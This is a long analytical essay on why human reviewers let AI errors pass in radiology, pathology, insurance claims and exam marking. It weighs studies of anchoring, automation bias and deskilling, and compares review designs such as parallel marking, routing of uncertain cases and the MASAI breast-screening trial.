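In all three studies, wrong advice misled the more experienced group less. Among the radiographers, students lost about 10 points and qualified staff about 4. Students said they changed their minds 33% of the time after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and qualified staff said they did so 19% of the time. Experience therefore seems to help, but even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were still wrong more than half the time. The results for the Greek teachers suggest that higher qualifications alone may not help.

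Leroy and colleagues suggest that experience can also be a disadvantage, because experienced clinicians may rely too much on their own judgement and ignore good advice. When the software was right, their fully trained clinicians were right in 9 of 16 decisions and trainees in 11 of 16. A difference of two decisions is too small to establish this theory on its own, and the other studies don't support it. The experienced radiologists used correct suggestions slightly better than the beginners did, and qualified radiographers gained at least as much from correct advice as students did.

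### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians at all levels reject some correct advice. In the Madrid simulation, the doctors' first diagnosis differed from a correct suggestion on the screen in 16 of 89 consultations. Radiographers and students were still wrong in 37% of the decisions where the AI gave them the right answer.

Doctors can change their answers in response to AI advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American doctors a video of a patient with possible heart trouble, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The doctors answered four questions, received advice from GPT-4 and could then revise their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white male patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black female patient, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

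Much of the improvement came from one question. Only 12% of the doctors initially chose the correct answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department with a full dose of aspirin. Most of the others wanted a stress test within two or three days. The researchers randomised which patient appeared in the video but gave every doctor AI advice, so the study can't show how much the doctors would have improved just by thinking again. GPT-4 also worked from a text that described a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing, which the doctors had to spot for themselves. The researchers think this made little difference, because the patient's risk category was the same with or without the abnormality.

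When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question again in May 2024, it sometimes mistakenly recommended the stress test. In those cases, its answer would have given a doctor who had made the same mistake no reason to reconsider.

In another trial, access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of complex written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 along with their normal resources and 74% for those who couldn't use it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial didn't test these explanations, so it can't show how much of the 16-point gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors using it came from dismissing correct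 suggestions.

Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked patch on an image in seconds, and AI support raised cancer detection in a large screening trial. But a doctor checking a diagnosis built from a long and confusing history has to redo much of the diagnostic work. This could reasonably explain why the results differ, though nobody has tested it directly.

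### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work through a case like a panel of doctors. Both the AI and the doctors had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

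These figures compare the AI with doctors working separately, but they also imply a limit on how much a reviewer could improve accuracy. If a doctor has a 36% chance of being right on each of the hardest cases, whether or not the AI is right, then in 100 such cases the doctor would get right about 6 of the 17 that the AI gets wrong. The doctor would also get wrong about 53 of the 83 that the AI gets right. A reviewer who always knew whom to believe would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%, while one who always preferred their own answer would lower it to 36%. Even a doctor who corrected all 6 errors would do net harm by replacing the AI's right answer with a wrong one in just 7 of the 53 cases.

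Doctors would contribute even less if they tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI. The Madrid simulation suggests that they often do, since doctors who had not seen the AI's mistakes made the same ones in 40% of cases. Green's objection that institutions ask people to correct systems that outperform them fully applies here.

A reviewer can sometimes find the error without solving the case, which the calculation doesn't account for. A doctor who couldn't have diagnosed a rare disease may still know that last year's biopsy ruled it out. So the figures are stronger evidence against having a generalist replace the AI's diagnosis with their own than against having one check it for conflicts with facts the system didn't have.

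The number of such facts depends on how closely the test resembles a hospital. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised an earlier version of the Microsoft study because it compared the AI with only 21 doctors, who had no textbooks or colleagues to consult. The new study partly answers this criticism by giving doctors access to textbooks and the internet. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that doctors scored 22% without these materials, so access raised their score by 14 points but still left them far behind the AI. The criticism about colleagues still applies, since Park notes that the comparison did not include the specialists or whole teams who normally handle cases this hard.

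Simulated cases also leave out much of the information clinicians rely on. They give the AI examination findings already put into words, so it never has to judge whether an abdomen is rigid or whether a frightened patient is playing down the pain. Cusacovich and colleagues list body language and unclear examination results among the things missing from their own virtual patients. Real patients may also refuse a test or be unable to afford a treatment.

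The test could also have missed rare failures. Park puts the number of journal cases at 304. If the AI made a particular dangerous mistake once in 1,000 patients, there would be about a 74% chance that it never appeared in a test of that size. A hospital that used the system for 100,000 patients would see the mistake about 100 times. The simulation did not establish patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Park reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

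These objections are a reason to keep someone who examines the patient, and to test whether that person catches the errors that simulations leave out. They don't show that a human reviewer would find the AI's failures, because a doctor who has seen it succeed hundreds of times may be less ready when it fails.

### Review in everyday practice

There is much less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who hadn't, but it did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ detectably either. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show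 whether doctors corrected the chatbot's mistakes, because a few wrong diagnoses would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the investigative newsroom ProPublica on a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna accepted the procedure, and sent claims that didn't match to a company doctor for rejection. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

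At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 reviews took about 100 hours. Ten minutes per claim would have taken 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full time for the two months. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that reviewers signed off on rejections in batches without opening patients' files. Working in batches makes that speed physically possible, but it also means the reviewers couldn't have considered any individual patient.

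Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software that matched codes, with no AI or algorithm involved, and that it helped to pay doctors faster. It also said the checks took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. Patients could still face the bill for that treatment, however. Cigna's description of the software may well be right, and it matters for laws that apply only to AI, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the review. A doctor's signature on a rejection implies a medical judgement, and a doctor who spends a second on a claim hasn't made one, whatever software selected it.

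The reporting doesn't establish how many of the rejections were wrong. If the list of acceptable diagnoses was sound, most of the rejections may have been correct. The review times show only that the doctors could not have found the exceptions, such as a patient whose records justified a test even though the diagnosis code did not.

Patients have since sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action against Cigna proceed. The patients' insurance plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge found it plausible that leaving the decision to an algorithm broke that promise. A month earlier, a federal judge in Minnesota had let contract claims proceed against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinical staff and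 doctors made coverage decisions. The company says the tool guides staff but doesn't decide coverage.

Both rulings came before any trial and decided only whether the patients had a case, so neither established what the reviewers had done. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. As with the Texas test scores, people mostly challenge results that look wrong, so 90% is not the tool's error rate. If the 0.2% figure is right, appeals could have corrected only a tiny share of any errors.

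In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, told private insurers in the programme that they may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. An insurer breaks the rules if it relies on an algorithm's prediction from other patients' data instead of the patient's own history, the treating doctor's recommendation and the clinical notes.

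In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. The increase doesn't prove that the additional denials were wrong or that automation caused them.

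## Why do trained reviewers let AI errors pass?

A Cigna doctor who spent about a second on a claim could not have found a mistake in it. The teachers and clinicians in the experiments had more time and usually had the evidence in front of them, yet they left many wrong results unchanged. Researchers have tested some of the possible causes better than others.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have seen, wherever the number comes from. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with the answer. Automation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to give an output extra weight,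 or check it less carefully, because a machine produced it.

If a lecturer would have given an essay 70 but gives it 66 after seeing an AI mark of 62, the cause could be trust in the AI or the influence of the number itself. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the number the same and changing who supposedly produced it, as the Greek experiment did. Its teachers missed much of the error even when they thought a colleague had made it, which automation bias can't explain. Sánchez describes a similar experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an "AI" or a "human expert", and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Much of the harm may therefore come from seeing wrong advice, whoever gives it.

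Reviewers make commission errors when they follow a wrong output, as when a radiologist accepts the wrong category for a mammogram. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a cancer because the software put no box around it. A radiologist can compare a wrong category with the image, but to find an unflagged cancer they have to search the whole image as if the software weren't there, which is the work it was supposed to save. The main evidence on omission is the study of ten NHS readers, who found far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they had its help than when they worked without it. The readers had no number to anchor on, so anchoring can't explain that result. They probably left some of the searching to the system.

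### How far pathologists moved towards the AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI's estimates influenced 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, a figure laboratories need because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. They first made their estimates without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. The AI was a working system that was accurate on about half of the images. In each round, participants had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

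AI assistance reduced the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a laboratory often needs to know whether a sample is above or below a threshold, in this case the 25% required for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

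Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is their share of all 560 estimates. That total includes estimates where the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start, so the rate among cases that could have gone wrong in this way must be higher. However, the AI may not have caused all 38 mistakes. Nobody made a second estimate without it, and people whose estimates are typically off by 13 points will sometimes cross the 25% line anyway.

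To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the participant's own first estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

If the AI's figure was 10 points higher than a participant's own, the final estimate was therefore about 4.4 points higher. Adjusting in this way can be reasonable, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates usually beats either one. The problem is that participants could not ignore bad advice. They gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, but still gave it 0.30 when it was further away. Participants could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent, although a second look would tend to improve a poor first estimate even without advice.

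Under time pressure, the weight given to the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful changes both with and without the countdown, but their average distance from the truth rose from 19 points to 28 with it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because the errors varied widely and a difference of this size between two groups of 19 could easily be chance. A countdown on each image also differs from normal laboratory work, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

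### The effort of objecting

Even reviewers who suspect an error may let it pass if objecting means more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 crowdworkers (people paid to do short online tasks). Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had written but presented as extracted by an AI system, and participants said whether it was correct. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

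Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures as a result, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject figures without making them worse at telling right from wrong. If the AI were usually right, as it should be in a school or hospital, rejecting fewer correct figures might even reduce the total number of errors, but a student could still receive a wrong mark because correcting it took too long.

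Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three tables contained only correct or only wrong figures, and whether participants were offered a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. Neither made a difference to how participants judged the remaining tables. But the bonus was small and most people could expect not to win it, so it is a weak test of motivation. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Participants were right 27% of the time without the model and 9% with it, and paying them for accuracy raised the 9% only to 16%. Low motivation seems to be part of the problem, but probably the smaller part.

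Some errors got through because participants didn't recognise them. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Each type of error appeared in very few tables, so the percentages partly reflect how hard those tables were. Still, a lecturer could easily show the same pattern, spotting a wrong date in an AI comment but not a misreading of the argument.

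The participants were not teachers or clinicians, and nobody's grade or health depended on their answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with crowdworkers on tutoring decisions, which gives some idea of how much this matters. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5%. That gap is too small to justify dismissing results from crowdworkers.

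### Why sceptics caught more errors

A week before the task, 1,230 of Beck and colleagues' participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those with more negative attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers think sceptics were less likely to accept the AI's figures uncritically. But they also rejected more correct figures, and the task favoured sceptics because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If an AI system is wrong once in 100 results, the same suspicion could do more harm than good. Sceptics may also have differed in other ways, such as being better with numbers.

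The Greek teachers disliked AI grading on the whole but still deferred to harsh AI marks. Despite the apparent contradiction, this result and Beck and colleagues' finding can both be true, because Beck and colleagues compared individuals with different attitudes, whereas the Greek attitude scores are averages. The most sceptical Greek teachers may have corrected more than the others. A general objection to AI grading also gives a teacher no reason to doubt a particular mark.

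Telling staff to be more sceptical may not help them catch AI errors. The German research centre TRR 318 reports on an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images using AI advice that got worse over time. Telling participants to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

### Does a short lesson about AI help?

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether people accept fewer errors once they know how a language model works. They gave 19 Estonian students in their last year of school a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. These students spent about four minutes on it. Another 17 read only a general introduction. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, and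 half of those answers were wrong.

| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a correct answer | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the difference in rejecting correct answers was statistically significant. With 36 students, the experiment could have missed a useful reduction in accepted errors, but the results don't suggest that the students became better judges. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious of all answers. Calculated from the group averages, d′, which measures how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones, was about 0.4 for students who had read the full text and 0.7 for the others.

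Students who took longer to decide likewise accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones. Students who rightly rejected an answer often failed to find the correct one themselves. Across both groups, students accepted 52% of the wrong answers, replaced 33% with another wrong answer, and solved the puzzle correctly in the remaining 15% of cases.

Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised checking and challenging a chatbot's answers. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve science problems, sometimes with a suggested prompt that left out important information. After using one of these prompts, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, and the others 28%. But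 the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. They also measured how pupils questioned the chatbot, which is different from how many wrong answers they accepted. Neither study tested professionals, and the doctors in Pakistan still followed flawed advice after 20 hours of training.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

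If an AI system is wrong once in 100 results and a reviewer checks 50 a day, the reviewer will get a wrong result about once every two days, and about 60% of days will have none.

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. When half the images contained one, volunteers missed 7% of them. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect among radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during normal screening, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the cases had cancer.

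One reason is that as AI errors become rarer, a larger share of a reviewer's objections are mistaken. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 results were wrong, and 60 of reviewer C's 100 changes were justified. If only 10 in 1,000 were wrong and C's catch rate and false override rate stayed the same, C would make about 50 changes, of which only 6 would be justified. A reviewer who learns that nearly nine in ten of their objections are mistaken has good reason to object less often, and will then miss more real errors.

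In the experiments on AI advice, the AI was often wrong. It gave wrong suggestions 30% of the time in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 50% in Puppart and Aru's, and 57% in the part of Beck and colleagues' that counted. If systems in everyday use are wrong much less often, the research on rare targets suggests that reviewers at work may catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did, though far fewer errors will reach them. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used an error rate near 1%, and checking an essay mark is not much like searching an image.

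### Does regular use of AI weaken reviewers' skills?

Reviewers who rely on AI every day might also lose the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

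The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes over the same months could explain the drop. The most obvious is a heavier workload, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. The patients also changed, although adjusting for age and sex changed the result little. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck.

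In the paper's later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the tool was introduced. This result is hard to interpret because AI tools of this kind usually raise detection. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that the tool couldn't make up for it, or something about the later period may have lowered detection with and without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

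A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline in detection without AI, according to the October 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. It followed doctors for three years and over 4,700 matched colonoscopies, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. The editorial describes the Polish decline as concentrated among less experienced doctors, but Budzyń and colleagues studied only experienced ones, so inexperience can't explain why the two studies disagree.

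*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a similar result outside medicine. Over four weeks of sessions with a helpful chatbot, people became worse at spotting misinformation unaided. The decline was steepest right after they used the chatbot, which could mean dependence or tiredness. Neither this study nor the colonoscopy research measured whether people with weaker skills let more AI errors pass.

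### Which causes have the strongest evidence?

Ranked by how good the evidence is, and not by how much harm each cause does, the order is roughly this:

1. Wrong suggestions pull reviewers towards them. Experiments with teachers, doctors and pathologists all point this way, though they don't settle how much is anchoring and how much is trust in machines.
2. Rare errors are easier to miss. The effect is well established for visual search, including among radiologists at work, but researchers still need to test it on AI errors.
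3. Objecting takes effort. A large randomised experiment supports this, but the effect was small and the participants were crowdworkers. The evidence that time pressure adds to the problem is weaker.
4. Reviewers lack the expertise to recognise some errors. Less experienced clinicians followed wrong advice more often in several studies, but these compared different people and some were tiny.
5. Reviewers search less when a system searches for them. The fall in detection was large, but the evidence comes mainly from ten readers and a set of cases chosen to include many AI errors.
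6. Reviewers trust AI too much or know too little about how it fails. The link with attitudes is only a correlation, and attempts to teach or encourage scepticism have had mixed results.
7. Regular use of AI erodes skill. The main study has no comparison group, and a longer one found no decline.

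## Which ways of organising review catch more errors, and at what cost?

Short lessons about AI have had mixed results, so changing how review is organised may work better than warning reviewers. An institution can change what reviewers see, when they see it and which cases they receive. For example, a university might hide the AI mark until the lecturer has recorded one, or give lecturers only the essays that are difficult for the system. These choices determine which errors reviewers can catch and how many hours the review takes.

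### Ofqual's analysis of human review

Williamson notes in Ofqual's January 2026 working paper that having an examiner review every AI mark brings no gain in efficiency, and that examiners may still anchor on the AI mark or approve it uncritically.

Checking a mark is also a different task from giving one. Williamson cites Graydon and Lehman's warning that people may perform worse at checking than at the original task. The risk is greatest when most of the material is correct and the process lets the checker skip the thinking that the original task requires. An examiner marking a history essay has to work out what it argues and how well the evidence supports it, but an examiner who sees a mark of 17 already on the screen only has to decide whether 17 looks reasonable. An exam board therefore can't assume that its best markers will be its best checkers.

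Parallel marking avoids anchoring because the examiner marks the script without seeing the AI mark. When the two marks differ widely, a reviewer has to weigh one against the other, which requires some knowledge of how examiners and the AI each tend to go wrong. Williamson adds that the board must monitor whether large gaps affect some groups of students more than others, perhaps because the model reacts to language patterns unrelated to the mark scheme. Parallel marking saves no marking time, because an examiner still marks every script.

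The cheaper designs have other problems. If examiners check only a sample, the board needs a lot of evidence that the AI marks are valid and unbiased, and experts don't agree on how much would be enough. If examiners mark only the scripts that the system flags, students in the same exam are assessed in different ways. A board could also split the mark scheme, with the AI system judging spelling and the examiner judging the argument, but it would have to make sure that they don't both give credit for the same quality.

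Review requires more than reading time. Williamson argues that a board should evaluate the whole marking process, including the work of validating the system and investigating errors. She cites researchers who recommend testing an automated marker on the answers to each new exam, which means that people must mark some of those answers first. In the longer term, if far fewer teachers work as examiners, fewer people will have the expertise to notice that an AI mark is wrong.

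Williamson compared the designs by reasoning rather than in a trial, but a British pilot ran into the same difficulties. Jisc, a UK body that supports technology in education, had 38 colleges and universities try AI marking and feedback tools. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes the risks that AI feedback will steer educators and that they will glance at the work and click "next". It explains that diligent staff might do this because they adopted the tools to reduce their workload, and thoroughly checking every result would defeat that purpose.

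### What it costs to review 10,000 scripts

Suppose an exam board has 10,000 scripts, each of which takes an examiner six minutes to mark. The AI system gets 1,000 of the marks wrong. It flags the 20% of scripts it rates as most difficult, and these include 60% of the wrong marks. The figures are illustrative, and for simplicity we assume that an examiner who marks a script independently always gives the correct mark.

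| Arrangement | Examiner hours | Wrong AI marks that an examiner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners mark every script, then compare with the AI | 1,000, plus review of large gaps | 1,000 |
| Examiners check every AI mark for one minute | 167 | 1,000, for a minute each |
| Examiners mark the 20% that the system flags | 200 | 600 |
| Examiners mark a random 20% | 200 | About 200 |

Flagging leaves 400 wrong marks that no examiner sees. With the one-minute check, examiners see every wrong mark, but to leave no more than 400 errors they must catch 60% of the wrong marks without changing any correct ones. If they wrongly change just 2% of the 9,000 correct marks, they add 180 errors and must catch 78% of the wrong marks to match flagging. That seems very unlikely in a minute per script, given that the Greek teachers left about half of a three-point error in place even with the right answers beside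 it.

Reviewing flagged scripts finds errors efficiently, but extending review to the other scripts is much less efficient. Examiners spend 20 minutes on flagged scripts for each wrong mark they find, because 30% of those scripts have one. Only 5% of the other 8,000 do. If those errors are evenly spread, marking another 1,000 scripts would take 100 hours and find 50 errors, or two hours for each. A board that wants to find nearly all the errors therefore needs examiners to mark nearly all the scripts.

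### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI output

Hiding the AI mark until the examiner has recorded one addresses anchoring directly. Seeing the anchor later does seem to weaken its effect. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants saw an anchor number either before or after background information, then estimated quantities. Each score was the distance between the estimate and the anchor, divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so 0 means the estimate stayed at the anchor. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the information.

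If the same scores applied to an essay that deserved 70 and had an AI mark of 60, a reviewer who saw the AI mark first would give about 65, and one who saw it second would give about 67. But this was a general experiment on anchoring, not on marking, and the paper reports a smaller effect size than its averages and spreads imply. The people who saw the anchor second also hadn't committed to an estimate beforehand, so the experiment supports delaying the AI mark more than it supports having reviewers record their own judgement first.

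A recorded judgement may also give little protection if the reviewer can revise it. The pathology staff studied by Rosbach and colleagues had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, but the AI's estimate still influenced their final answers almost as much as their own did. It would probably be safer to let the first mark stand unless another examiner changes it, or to combine the two marks by a fixed rule.

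AI-first review also discourages people from admitting doubt. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. A lecturer who would have sent a puzzling essay to a colleague might similarly settle for the AI mark. This matters because many institutions depend on reviewers to refer difficult cases.

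"Cognitive forcing" means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance on AI, but users rated them less favourably than interfaces that required less effort. An examiner under pressure could also enter any plausible mark just to reveal the AI's. A board that uses this design should therefore check how long examiners take to record the first mark.

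Some participants in the Jisc pilot used a lighter version called dual marking. The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI feedback, then comments on both the work and the feedback. The system uses these comments to write a second draft of the feedback. The educator concentrates on the overall quality of the work and a few striking features, while the AI system goes through the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback. Jisc calls this approach successful, but its evidence comes from discussions and feedback forms, not from a count of errors.

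Dual marking can also leave an educator without an independent judgement on each criterion. If their notes cover only the general quality of an essay, they will see a wrong AI verdict on, say, the use of sources before they have thought about it themselves. It is unclear whether dual marking saves time. In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026), Jisc's Tom Moule suggests that the benefit may instead be richer and faster feedback for the same effort.

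### Sending uncertain cases to people

Routing saves time by sending people only the flagged cases. It should also make errors easier to find, because they are more common among those cases. In the 10,000-script example, nearly one in three flagged scripts has a wrong mark, compared with one in ten of all scripts. Reviewers will still miss errors that the system makes confidently, because those cases aren't flagged.

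*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows that routing an AI model's low-confidence answers to people can focus review on likely errors, but that an institution can lose this benefit by showing reviewers the model's answers. The model was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions selected for its low confidence. The researchers gave people different kinds of help with these questions. Showing them the model's top two answers made them much more accurate where the model was right, but brought no meaningful gain where it was wrong. People who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not.

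The routing sent the right cases to reviewers, but showing them the model's answers undermined their review. The researchers did not see this pattern when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers to it. An exam board that routes difficult scripts to examiners should therefore hide the AI mark from them, as Texas does with its human scorers.

Scripts can be sent to a human marker for reasons other than the system's low confidence. OpRaise found that AI marks were least reliable at grade boundaries and for the best and worst essays. A university could have lecturers mark every essay that the AI system places within two marks of a boundary, which would include a First that the system had reduced to 69. But the models also pull marks towards the middle, so a rule based on the AI mark will miss some errors, such as a failing essay that the system gives a 55,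 well away from any boundary.

### The MASAI trial: one radiologist or two

The best evidence for routing comes from Swedish breast screening. The MASAI researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which a risk score determined whether one or two did. The AI also marked suspicious findings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI-supported group went to a single reader.

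Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers and colleagues added findings from two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
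| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Some reviews instead give detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Sánchez explains that the rates in these reviews come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

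Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, which is 12% fewer. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial didn't prove a reduction, and the result is less clear than many news reports suggested. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The result narrowly met that standard. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), but the researchers present these differences as descriptive only.

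The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. The women were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have had similar numbers of cancers to begin with. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found later, for example at the next screening, or might never have caused harm. Two years isn't long enough to tell how many were dangerous tumours that were better found early and how many were harmless ones that led to unnecessary treatment. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. About half of those 23 were high-grade, the more worrying kind.

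MASAI compared two complete ways of working, which is the comparison a hospital needs when choosing between them. It can't show how much of the benefit came from the routing and how much from the marks on the images, or how often radiologists corrected the AI system. It also doesn't support leaving low-risk images unread, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

An exam board can't simply copy MASAI's design, which saved time by removing the second reader from most mammograms. English exam scripts usually have only one marker, so removing one would leave no human marker at all. A closer equivalent would be to keep one examiner for every script and use AI scores to decide which scripts get a second. This would cost more than marking does now but would catch errors that currently go unnoticed.

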